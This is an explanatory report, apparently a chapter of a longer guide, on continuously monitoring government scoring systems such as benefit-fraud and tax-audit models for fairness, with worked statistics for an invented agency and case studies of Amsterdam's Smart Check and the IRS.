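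The 2023 text of Canada's directive requires departments to monitor a system's outcomes regularly for unintended results and compliance with the law. It does not set a fairness measure or limit either. All three sets of rules formally require monitoring, but they do not generally require automated or real-time fairness checks.

Andrews (2022), in *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a stricter standard for Australia. Every agency should be able to explain how it would monitor, in real time, its decisions, their accuracy and their legal authority. Checking legal authority matters because a fairness monitor could easily have missed the main fault in Robodebt. Income averaging was unlawful for everyone, so comparing groups might not have revealed the problem.

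### Building a monitor for the claims system

The invented benefits agency's software flags 600 of 10,000 claims a month, 5% of those in Group A and 10% of those in Group B. The agency has to start by choosing what to measure, and the measures become available at different times. Suppose that an investigation usually takes three months:

| Measure | What the agency needs | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
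| Selection rate | The flags and each person's group | The same day |
| Precision | Finished investigations | After about three months |
| False positive rate | Finished investigations and an estimate of missed overpayments | After about three months |
| Detection rate | Investigations of randomly chosen unflagged claims | After about three months, if the agency does them |

The false positive rate is the best main measure for monitoring, as it is for an audit, and the selection rate is a useful early warning. A sudden jump in Group B's selection rate is a reason to check the software before three months of investigations have been started, though it doesn't prove that the software has become unfair.

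The agency must then link each decision to the person's group. It can keep the group data in a separate system that returns only totals, so neither the software nor the caseworkers have access to any individual's group. The European Union's new provision on using sensitive data to detect bias specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. The claims software would be such a system if the agency retrained it on investigations that the software had triggered. But the duty to delete the data after correcting the bias suits a one-time correction better than a monitor that needs the data every month.

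Early outcome data can be misleading because easy cases close first. If an investigator can clear a correct claim in a day but needs months to establish an overpayment, the March flags will seem to have very low precision in April and much better precision in June. The agency should group cases by the month in which the software flagged them, and wait until nearly all the cases in a group are closed before calculating precision. The wait is much longer for some systems, such as COMPAS, the American reoffending score. It predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, so its measured error rates will always be two years out of date.

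The agency should also set the limit before launch, and it should not rely on statistical significance alone. It handles about 96,000 claims a year from Group A and 24,000 from Group B, so even selection rates of 5.0% and 5.4% would differ significantly, though few people would stop a system over that difference. A limit such as "the false positive rates may differ by at most two percentage points" is a policy decision about how much inequality to accept, and the current gap of 5.2 points would exceed it.

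Finally, the agency should name an official to receive alerts, set a deadline for a reply and decide in advance what that official may do. Andrews writes that a monitoring system is pointless without skilled staff who can act on its findings or pass them on. When an alert arrives, a sensible first check is whether the data feed has broken, since a missing file can look exactly like a change in fairness.

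### How many cases a test needs

A gap between two groups can arise by chance, so the monitor needs a statistical test. The usual convention allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap (the significance level) and demands an 80% chance of noticing a gap of a given size (the power). If the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of cases required from each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

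The agency needs about 430 claims from each group to tell selection rates of 5% and 10% apart, and about 80 flagged cases from each to tell precision of 40% from 20%. Group B has 2,000 claims and 200 flags a month, so one month of data is enough for both tests, though the precision test has to wait for the investigations to finish.

Collecting enough cases takes much longer for smaller groups. Suppose a language minority makes 100 claims a month and the software flags 10% of them. The agency needs more than four months to collect 430 claims, and eight months to collect 80 flagged cases. If it compares the minority with a much larger group, it needs only a little over 40 flagged cases, but collecting them still takes about four months. An agency that deleted its logs after the AI Act's minimum of six months could lose the older cases before it had collected enough.

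Smaller gaps also take more claims to detect. Telling apart selection rates of 7.5% and 10% takes about 2,000 claims per group, nearly five times as many as for 5% and 10%. Combining characteristics, for example to examine older women in Group B, shrinks the groups further. Faster software would not help, because the delay comes from waiting for enough people to apply. For a very small group, reading each flagged case carefully will probably reveal more than a monthly test.

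### Repeated checks and false alarms

A monitor tests repeatedly, and each test can raise a false alarm. If the agency ran one independent test a month at the 5% level, a perfectly fair system would still have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). With three independent comparisons a month, the chance would be 84%. Officials who receive several false alarms will soon stop reading the alerts.

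The agency could make each test stricter by dividing the 5% threshold by twelve. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year below 5%, but the agency then needs about 760 claims per group, rather than about 430, to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 10%. It would also have to recalculate the correction if it wanted to check weekly or continue into a second year.

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) uses a sequential test, which stays valid however often the agency looks at the results. The test can be pictured as a series of bets by a sceptic who starts with €1 and suspects that the software flags Group B more often. She takes the claims in pairs, one from each group, and stakes 40% of her money on each pair before she sees the result. If the software flagged only the Group B claim, her money grows by 40%. If it flagged only the Group A claim,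 she loses 40% of her money. If it flagged both or neither, her money stays the same.

When the two groups have the same selection rate, gains and losses are equally likely, so the game is fair. The chance that she ever reaches €20 is then at most 5%, no matter how long she plays. If 1,000 such sceptics started with €1 each and more than 50 of them typically reached €20 and stopped, those winners would together hold more than the €1,000 that everyone brought, which cannot happen on average in a fair game.

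With the agency's actual rates, the software flags only the Group B claim in 9.5% of pairs and only the Group A claim in 4.5%. The sceptic now reaches €20 after about 350 pairs on average. Group B makes 2,000 claims a month, so the alarm would typically sound within a week. In general, her wealth *W* changes with each pair according to

*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ × [1 + *λ*ₜ(*b*ₜ − *a*ₜ)]

where *a* and *b* are 1 if the software flagged the claim from that group and 0 if it did not, and *λ* is the stake. The alarm sounds when *W* reaches 1/*α*, which is 20 for a false alarm rate *α* of 5%. A real monitor does not know the size or direction of the gap in advance. The version by Chugg and colleagues adjusts the stake according to earlier pairs, so it usually needs somewhat more cases than the sceptic with her well-chosen 40%.

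The same method can include a tolerance so that trivial gaps do not trigger the alarm. The test subtracts the tolerance from each difference, which slightly lowers the payoff of every bet. If the agency tolerates two percentage points, detecting a true gap of five points takes nearly three times as many pairs as it would with no tolerance. To monitor false positive rates instead of selection rates, the agency would pair only people whose payments had turned out to be correct.

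Monitoring can also use unevenly sampled cases, as long as the agency knows each case's chance of selection. For example, if the agency investigates one in ten unflagged claims at random, each claim it investigates from that group counts ten times. But every kind of case, including unflagged claims, must have some chance of entering the data.

Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with conventional tests on data about credit defaults, the US census and health insurance. When they repeated a conventional test on each new batch of data without correction, it sometimes detected unfairness faster than the betting test, but only with a false alarm rate above 50%. With a correction that halved the permitted error for each new batch, it was slower than the betting test. They also ran a fair model for 400 steps, then switched to an unfair one. The betting test stayed within its false alarm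 limit, while the corrected conventional test sometimes exceeded its own.

These were standard research datasets that already included the true outcomes, so the experiments did not reproduce the months an agency spends waiting for investigations. The test is also guaranteed to detect only a gap that lasts, and may miss one that opens and closes again. If temporary staff mishandled Group B's claims for two weeks every December, the sceptic could win a little each time and lose it again by spring.

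### Monitors that give a running estimate

A betting test shows only whether the evidence of a gap is strong enough. Officials deciding what to do will also want to know how large the gap is. Computer scientists in runtime verification, which checks programs while they run, have built monitors that report its size after every decision. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023) study systems whose decisions change the people they later judge in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*. For example, a bank that refuses loans to one group can affect that group's future credit scores. Their monitor doesn't need access to the bank's model, so an outside body could run it.

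Such monitors need assumptions about how the system behaves. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (2023) covers systems that the monitor can observe only in part, but it requires that their behaviour has reached a stable long-run pattern and that someone can state how quickly the influence of past behaviour fades. A benefits agency could hardly guarantee either condition in a year with a recession or a new benefits law.

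*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) describes a way to estimate fairness from the decisions an opaque system actually makes, with an error margin for each estimate. Some margins are reliable at a single moment chosen in advance, while wider ones are reliable at all moments together. An official who checks a dashboard every morning and acts on the first bad result needs the wider margins, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. The researchers have also built tools that alter a system's decisions to keep it within a fairness limit. In a benefits agency, changing a person's result because of their group could itself be unlawful discrimination, so it is safer to use monitoring only to alert staff.

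*Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) also distinguishes the outcomes so far from the tendency that produced them. A fair coin can land heads seven times in ten, and software that is equally likely to wrongly flag people from each group can, by bad luck, wrongly flag more people from Group B in one month. Those people were still investigated, so the agency might owe them an apology even though the software doesn't need fixing.

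The most practical of these tools is a program that Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, have released publicly. The user writes a fairness condition in one line, and the program plots the rates for each group and marks every violation with a red bar. For the claims system, the alarm condition would be

|P(flagged | payment correct, Group B) − P(flagged | payment correct, Group A)| > 0.02

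The program can calculate rates over the whole history or a recent window, such as the last 90 days. A short window shows a new problem sooner but contains fewer cases. The alarm goes off whenever the estimated gap exceeds the limit, even if the estimate is based on a dozen people. Users can reduce this problem by blending early estimates with an expected value, but unlike the betting test, this does not cap false alarms.

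Baumeister and colleagues tried the program on the COMPAS data and on the Google Play Store's content moderation decisions from December 2025, which Google must report to an EU database. Software alone handled more than 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month. The share for German content fluctuated, often falling below 80% but approaching 100% at weekends. Frequent measurement revealed this weekend pattern, which a yearly average would have hidden. The pattern does not establish that anyone was treated worse, because the data does not show which decisions were wrong. Both examples used records of past decisions, so they tested the calculations and the display but not whether anybody would respond to an alarm.

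### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's Smart Check is a rare publicly documented case of a system that passed its fairness test before launch and then produced different results on live cases. The city began designing it in 2019 to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city's welfare investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit homes unannounced, and more than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a higher share of cases, and select applications with less bias than its caseworkers did.

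The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, previous benefits and the number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to drop some variables but still opposed the project. In March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

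The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators examined the flagged cases again, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
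| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but a flag against them was more likely to be correct. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch cases in this data deserved an investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. Because these rates were so far apart, an imperfect model could not have equalized every measure. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

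By that measure, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' decisions, which agencies rarely do, and found that caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

The data scientists corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to cases that had deserved an investigation if the person had a Western nationality, and to cases that had not deserved one if the person did not. They gave less weight to the rest. This made the retrained model less likely to associate a non-Western background with errors. The gap by nationality almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers at finding applications worth checking.

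Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents even before the reweighting, and that the reweighting widened this gap. The city did not measure this effect. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that equal rates for migrants as a whole could similarly hide unequal rates for migrant women. An automatic monitor can miss such gaps too, because it raises alarms only about the groups it is set up to check.

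Smart Check's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing method on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also said the pilot would be monitored closely. The pilot ran in spring and summer 2023, though accounts differ on the exact months, and the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was barely better than they were at picking out cases that needed an investigation. Lighthouse Reports suspects the threshold for flagging was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved an investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of ordinary applicants. A higher threshold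 could have fixed the excessive flagging, but might not have fixed the reversed bias.

The city's own summary, on its research platform openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable, stating that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, that false positives decreased, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of performance are hard to reconcile. Lighthouse Reports used totals that the city calculated for it, and acknowledges that the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures. Lighthouse Reports also says that Smart Check replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so the two could not be compared over the same period, whereas the Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications.

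The accounts of bias are easier to reconcile, because 1,600 applications may be too few to establish whether the model was biased. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 women and 80 men were wrongly flagged, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the same relative gap would almost certainly be real. At the 10% rate, a reliable test would have needed about 3,200 applicants of each sex, four times the size of the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, asked for another 12 months, an extension of about the right order of magnitude.

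In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council agreed the following April. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. Groot Wassink's decision therefore made the city responsible for showing that it didn't, which seems right for a system that can send investigators to people's homes. The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

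Smart Check is strong evidence that a fairness test before launch is not enough, but weaker evidence for real-time alarms. The pilot had already ended when the city made its decision, and an automatic monitor would have had the same 1,600 applications to analyze. Applicants were protected because the pilot was short, the city compared groups using live results, and an official was willing to stop the project.

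Amsterdam then went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. A fairness monitor needs only data on decisions, groups and outcomes, so the city could monitor human decisions the same way. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

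## Why agencies rarely monitor continuously

Amsterdam compared groups on live cases because it had planned to run and evaluate a pilot. Few agencies seem to do this routinely, and several writers blame the frameworks that governments rely on. After auditing Barcelona's employment service, Galdón-Clavell concluded that "any point-in-time audit produces a snapshot of a moving target". *Who judges the judges?* (2026), on language models, describes a static audit as "frozen" at the moment of the check. *AI Trust OS* (2026), on company software, objects to treating compliance as "a periodic, human-mediated activity". *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (2026), on high-stakes systems in general, says frameworks should include "operational deployment control". *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* had already called for "more continuous measurement" in 2021, with fairness as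 an example.

This criticism combines three claims: that the rules do not require continuous monitoring, that agencies do not do it, and that it would prevent harm. Each claim needs its own evidence. Evidence that the rules do not require monitoring, for example, does not show that requiring it would make anyone better off.

### What the rules require and what agencies do

The American, European and Canadian rules all require some monitoring after launch, but none of them generally requires automated fairness checks. *Who judges the judges?* disagrees about Europe, reading Article 9 of the AI Act as explicitly requiring "a dynamic and continuous monitoring process". Article 9 does call risk management a "continuous iterative process", but the review it requires is "regular systematic review and updating", which a supplier could probably provide with a meeting every quarter. The critics are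 therefore right that the law doesn't require real-time checks, though they would be wrong to say that it requires nothing after launch.

Nobody seems to have counted how many agencies monitor automatically, which makes it harder to establish what agencies do. In the 2025 US inventory, agencies reported monitoring for 9% of high-impact systems, but most of the entries were blank. The figure also does not distinguish automatic alarms from a yearly check by two employees.

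The best evidence from inside an agency concerns the US tax service, the IRS. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), examines AI that helps choose which returns to audit and what to look for in them. One model suggests the three most promising issues on an individual's return, a job that 14 employees used to do by hand. Another scores the returns of companies with assets of $10 million to $250 million, and a third looks for risky returns among large partnerships.

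All of these models learn what ordinary returns look like and pick out unusual ones, without being trained on which past audits found unpaid tax. This may help them detect new schemes, but an unusual return can be correct, and only an audit will show whether it is. The IRS tested its models before launch, in pilots and on old audit results, but after launch it had no adequate process for checking whether they did better than the old methods. The division responsible for the company model had no specific data on how the resulting audits had turned out.

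Agencies rarely monitor continuously partly because tax audits are slow. Corporate audits closed in fiscal year 2023 had taken more than a year on average. For individual returns from 2021, the first audits began in October 2022 and the model ran for the last time in February 2023, so it could have learned only from audits that opened and closed within those few months. By April 2024, the IRS had used the partnership model to choose 82 returns for audit, but no results were available when TIGTA reported.

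TIGTA still thought the IRS could make better use of the results it had by dropping issues that the model keeps suggesting but that never lead to a correction, and adding issues that auditors keep finding on their own. The IRS could also set limits for model drift, a change over time in the accuracy of a model's predictions. An analyst could do all of this once a year. The IRS agreed, "subject to staffing constraints" and new Treasury guidance, and the inspectors general's joint website lists TIGTA's recommendations as open. The report supports the claim that agencies do not monitor, although TIGTA asked whether the models find unpaid tax and did not compare their effects on different groups.

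The IRS did face staffing constraints. Departures that spring came to 11% of its workforce and about 31% of its revenue agents, who carry out many of the audits, according to *IRS watchdog says AI could make for more productive tax audits* (2025), a post on the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes that cites another TIGTA report. Losing revenue agents leaves fewer people to read the monitoring results and reduces the number of finished audits that produce those results.

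Other agencies describe similar shortages. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* found about 20 of the compliance plans that agencies had to publish by the end of September 2025. In these plans, agencies again reported poor data, inadequate computing infrastructure and a lack of AI skills, and the Department of Energy used almost the same wording as the year before.

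### Measuring groups without group data

Monitoring a system for fairness requires data on which group each person belongs to. Tax returns in the United States do not include race, and a benefits agency may know that a claimant is disabled only if the benefit depends on disability.

European data protection law allows organisations to process data on ethnicity or health only on specific grounds. The AI Act of 2024 added a ground for detecting and correcting bias, but only for suppliers of high-risk systems, not for the agencies that bought them. The 2026 amendments moved the rule into a new Article 4a and extended it to agencies that use such systems. The bias must be likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, according to the European Parliament's summary of the legislation, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on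 artificial intelligence*.

The other data that suppliers must first rule out includes synthetic data, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Anyone monitoring live decisions should easily meet that condition, because data about invented claimants cannot show how software treated real ones.

*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, lists the change among the places where the amendments weaken or complicate safeguards. The concern is reasonable. The Dutch tax authority used nationality data it held to select parents for checks, and an agency that collects ethnicity for a fairness test could also use it for other purposes. Storing the data separately would reduce the risk, but people who distrust the agency may still refuse to answer. In Barcelona, 14.5% of records had no country of origin, even though it was a routine field.

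An agency that cannot ask can estimate. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on surnames with figures on neighbourhoods:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose 40% of claimants with a certain surname belong to Group B and the other 60% to Group A, and 3% of Group B but only 1% of Group A live in a certain district. For a claimant with that surname in that district, multiplying the surname share by the district share gives 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012 for Group B and 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for Group A. The chance that the claimant belongs to Group B is therefore 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.006), or about 67%.

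If the agency then assigns everyone to their likelier group, mislabeling can make the gap between the groups look smaller than it is. Suppose the method correctly labels 70% of Group B and 95% of Group A, and its mistakes are unrelated to who gets flagged. The true false positive rates in the invented agency are 3.1% and 8.3%, but the estimated rates would be 3.5% and 7.2%. The gap would appear to be 3.7 percentage points instead of 5.2. With a limit of two points, this would still trigger the alarm. But a true gap of 2.5 points would appear as less than 1.8, and the agency would wrongly conclude that it was within its limit.

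The mistakes can also exaggerate a gap. Software that uses postcodes may flag members of Group B more often if they live in districts where the group is concentrated, and the method recognises these members most easily. If the software flags 12% of the recognised members and about 5% of the others, the estimated gap in selection rates would be 5.4 points instead of the true 5.

Estimates can still reveal a large disparity that nobody could otherwise have measured. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Hadi Elzayn, Evelyn Smith and colleagues (2023) used names and addresses to estimate the race of American taxpayers. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it does not know anyone's race when it selects returns. The range is wide because they used two methods to handle the uncertainty about race. It is too wide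 for enforcing a limit of two percentage points, but even the low end shows that the IRS had a problem.

An agency can infer almost nothing about disability from names, but it could confidentially survey a random sample of claimants and link their answers to its decisions. The hypothetical agency would need about 2,150 responses to reach the 430 members of Group B required to distinguish a 10% selection rate from a 5% one. It might run such a survey once a year, but is unlikely to run one every month.

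### When the supplier runs the system

Barcelona Activa could not see how its supplier ranked candidates. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes how American agencies end up with the same problem. It covers 13 AI purchases at four agencies, involving 44 contracts and agreements. Because the sample was not random, it can show how the problem arises but not how common it is.

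The Federal Emergency Management Agency wanted generative AI to help communities plan for natural disasters. Officials used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. This limited the AI terms they could add, so they could not require the supplier to test the system after the award. The agency has since retired the system. At the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the whole government, a supplier of building maintenance software added a chatbot that nobody had asked for. If an agency has not defined what a tool should do, it has no standard for monitoring the tool's performance.

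Even an agency with good contract terms may not know what to test. Officials at the national standards institute told GAO that well-defined universal tests for AI do not exist because the systems vary too much. At Veterans Affairs, the team buying software to help assess benefit claims struggled to set criteria for choosing a supplier because it lacked technical experts. None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned, so the next buyer would have to rediscover the same problems. All four accepted GAO's recommendation to start keeping such records.

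GSA has gone further than most agencies. It repeatedly runs leading language models through the same tests and compares the results over time, partly to see whether a new version is worth its higher price. But these tests cover only the models, not decisions about people.

GSA's new contract clause, in force since 19 October 2026, gives agencies more power over suppliers. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause lets the government run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and suspend its use at any time. A supplier must report within seven days any "material change that materially increases" bias, weakens safeguards or makes the model perform worse. Law Zava (2026), in the blog post *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, highlights another useful provision, which gives the buyer notice of a change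 of model and access to the successor so that it can run its own tests.

The GSA contract clause addresses much of the complaint about suppliers, but only for large language models. According to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it applies when a large language model is a material feature of the purchase and handles government data. It would not cover a conventional model that scores benefit claims, or most facial recognition. For existing contracts, the contracting officer decides whether to add it. The supplier also has to notice that bias has increased, which it may be unable to do if only the agency knows what happened to each claimant. The clause gives the government a right to test but does not require any agency to do so.

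Some critics fear that agencies will misuse it. The clause also allows tests for "unsolicited ideological content". *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but says she does not know what that phrase means. A supplier might reasonably wonder whether an official could fail a model for political reasons. Publishing the tests and the limits in advance would remove some of that doubt.

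### Would it have prevented the harm?

No study appears to compare agencies with and without continuous monitoring, so the claim that such monitoring prevents harm rests on reasoning from past cases. Those cases support the claim less than its proponents suggest.

Robodebt's officials already had legal advice that the scheme was unlawful, and would have learned less from a monitoring alarm than from their lawyers. In Michigan, a live dashboard might even have reassured officials, because MiDAS recorded unanswered questionnaires as fraud and the dashboard would have counted them as detected cases. A person reading the files would have exposed the error. The state later withdrew 93% of the automated findings it re-examined. At that rate, officials who checked 30 findings in the first month could have expected to find about 28 wrong.

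The Dutch risk model supports the critics better, because comparing selection rates would have revealed the disparity early. But the authority itself had chosen citizenship as an input, and monitoring the model would not have covered the all-or-nothing repayment rule.

Galdón-Clavell cites Barcelona as evidence for continuous monitoring. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates there shrank over five years without any documented retraining or deliberate intervention, which shows that a single audit's findings can go out of date. However, yearly audits would have caught the gap at its widest, in 2017, and tracked its decline.

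Automation can also introduce faults. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that large audits of live systems need software to filter the data, which creates more room for error. If the invented agency's filter dropped claims with missing postcodes, its monitoring would leave out homeless claimants.

### Can a program decide what is fair?

The deeper objection is that a program cannot decide whether a difference between groups is unlawful. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell make this argument about European law in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021). Courts decide case by case which groups to compare, how serious the disadvantage is, what evidence to accept, and whether the organisation's justification is good enough. The law deliberately sets no fixed threshold that a programmer could copy.

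The claims software shows the difficulty. It flags 5% of Group A and 10% of Group B. Suppose the agency separates people with irregular earnings from those with steady earnings:

| | Group A flagged | Group B flagged | Precision in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular earnings | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 180 of 1,500 (12%) | 17% |
| Steady earnings | 280 of 7,000 (4%) | 20 of 500 (4%) | 50% |

Within each row, the software treats the two groups alike. The whole gap arises because three quarters of Group B have irregular earnings, compared with an eighth of Group A. A monitor would therefore raise an alert only if it did not adjust for earnings. The agency would say that irregular earnings are a legitimate reason for suspicion. A judge might answer that they are a poor reason, because flags on such people are correct only one time in six. No formula can settle that dispute, and whoever configures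 the monitor takes a side in it by choosing whether to adjust for earnings.

Wachter and her co-authors propose that organisations routinely calculate a statistic called conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of the people who got the bad outcome with its share of those who did not. Group B makes up 33% of the flagged claims and 19% of the rest, but the two shares are equal within each row of the table. The statistic gives courts and regulators a common starting point, and they then decide which conditions are legitimate. An agency could automate the calculation for both conditions and publish the results.

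Another worry is that a dashboard makes a system look respectable and distracts people from asking whether the agency should use it at all. Ben Green raised a similar concern about human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). After reviewing 41 policies, he argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies call for, so the policies legitimise faulty systems. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to get that justification approved after public review. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients took much the same position. It objected to screening everyone, and equal error rates would not have met that objection.

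Both objections are valid reasons not to let a monitor make the final judgment, but they don't rule out using one. Baumeister and colleagues present their monitor as a way to support human oversight, and they concede that earlier tools had serious shortcomings for this purpose. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) shows how to divide the work, using the example of software that evaluates job applicants' videos. The monitor does the counting, which people do badly. Some staff check individual applications as they arrive, for example for poor sound or an accent that the software misinterprets. Others watch for shifts in the ratings of whole groups. Compliance staff, who can be held accountable for the decision, then judge whether a reported problem really is a fairness problem.

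Agencies have to ask Green's question about whether a system should exist first, because monitoring won't prompt them to ask it. But once the system is running, evidence that most of its flags are wrong is a good reason to ask again.

### How often to check

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which is about the companies that build the most advanced models, proposes deciding how often to check each thing by how fast it can change. For an agency, it matters just as much how many people a fault would hurt before the next check.

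Suppose that an update to the claims software raises the false positive rate in Group B from 3.1% to 8.3%, so that it wrongly flags 100 more people a month. If the fault is equally likely to appear on any day, and the next check always catches it, the average number of extra people wrongly flagged is:

| Frequency of checks | Using selection rates | Using finished investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 600 | 900 |
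| Quarterly | 150 | 450 |
| Monthly | 50 | 350 |
| Continuous | About 20 | About 320 |

The last column is higher because investigations take three months. Continuous monitoring doesn't reach zero because it takes several days of claims to distinguish a real gap from chance. Moving from yearly to quarterly checks spares 450 people per fault, while moving from monthly to continuous checks spares about 30. For this agency, monthly checks would be reasonable as long as it keeps paying people during investigations. If it stops payments the same day, the 30 more families left without money are a strong argument for continuous monitoring.

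Real-time checks make most sense where software acts on many people at once, the harm is immediate and errors are discovered quickly. Automatic suspension of payments is the clearest case. Face matching at a border is another, because an officer who inspects the passport can often discover a wrong match within minutes. A service built on a supplier's language model also needs frequent checks, since the model can change overnight. The agency can rerun a fixed set of test cases on such a service every day without waiting for outcomes.

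Monthly or quarterly checks, plus one after every update or change in the law, are enough for a model that changes only when staff retrain it and whose errors take months to emerge. The IRS's company audits take more than a year, so even a quarterly comparison would mostly repeat the previous one. The agency would learn more about the 82 partnership returns by having someone read every file as it closes. Any of these agencies could still use an automatic alarm for technical faults, such as a missing data feed, because detecting them doesn't require group data or finished investigations.

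## Reviewing decisions and shutting systems down

Even frequent checks of an agency's software do not help the people it has already harmed until the agency acts on the results. The agency has to correct the decisions made about them, find other people affected by the same problem, change or suspend the software, and test it again before restarting it.

### After the audit

Suppose the invented benefits agency began using its software in March, and an auditor reports in September that the software wrongly flags 160 people in Group B each month. At Group A's false positive rate, it would wrongly flag only 60, but all 160 had correct payments. The agency therefore owes each of them a correction, as it does the 240 people wrongly flagged in Group A. It should close the investigations, refund any money it collected and remove marks of suspicion from their files, including copies it sent to other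 agencies. It should also correct the training data so that the next version of the software isn't trained on the same mistakes.

Over six months, the fault could affect up to 960 people in Group B. The agency can find most of them by searching its log for flags from the same version of the software, but the people it harmed most may be the hardest to find. In the audit example, the agency stopped payments to anyone who did not answer its letter within two weeks. Each month, this included 48 people in Group B and 24 in Group A whose payments were correct. If the agency records silence as proof of overpayment, as Michigan's MiDAS did, its files will show 88 correct flags a month in Group B instead of 40. Recorded precision would be 44% in Group B and 46% in Group A, so the agency's figures would show almost no disparity. The search therefore has to include flags the agency counted as correct,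 starting with unanswered letters.

M-25-21 requires agencies to mitigate the problems that monitoring finds, but not to look for others affected by them. Robodebt shows why this matters, since tribunals cleared people one at a time while the department kept pursuing everyone else.

Switching the software off and going back to random selection would spare some people in Group B, but it would increase wrongful investigations overall and catch far fewer overpayments. A better first step is to stop suspending payments, which prevents the worst harm and needs no new software. The agency can then investigate fewer people while it repairs the model. Before restarting, it should test the new version on claims that were not used to train it, against a limit set in advance, such as a false positive rate below 4% in Group B.

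### Can people catch the software's mistakes?

An agency might instead promise that a person will review every flag. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveys 41 policies on human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, so an agency can avoid the restrictions by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. Another 14 rely on officials' discretion to disagree with the software. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input but do not define it.

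*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* reviews evidence that people trust software too much and also overrule it badly. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining the software's reasoning sometimes made people trust its wrong answers more. Training reduced automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, but did not eliminate it.

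Green thinks the problem is the job reviewers are given. Agencies adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the original prediction. The arrangement also shifts blame onto the staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, even though the chief had admitted that the facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the people who chose the system more responsible than those who operated it.

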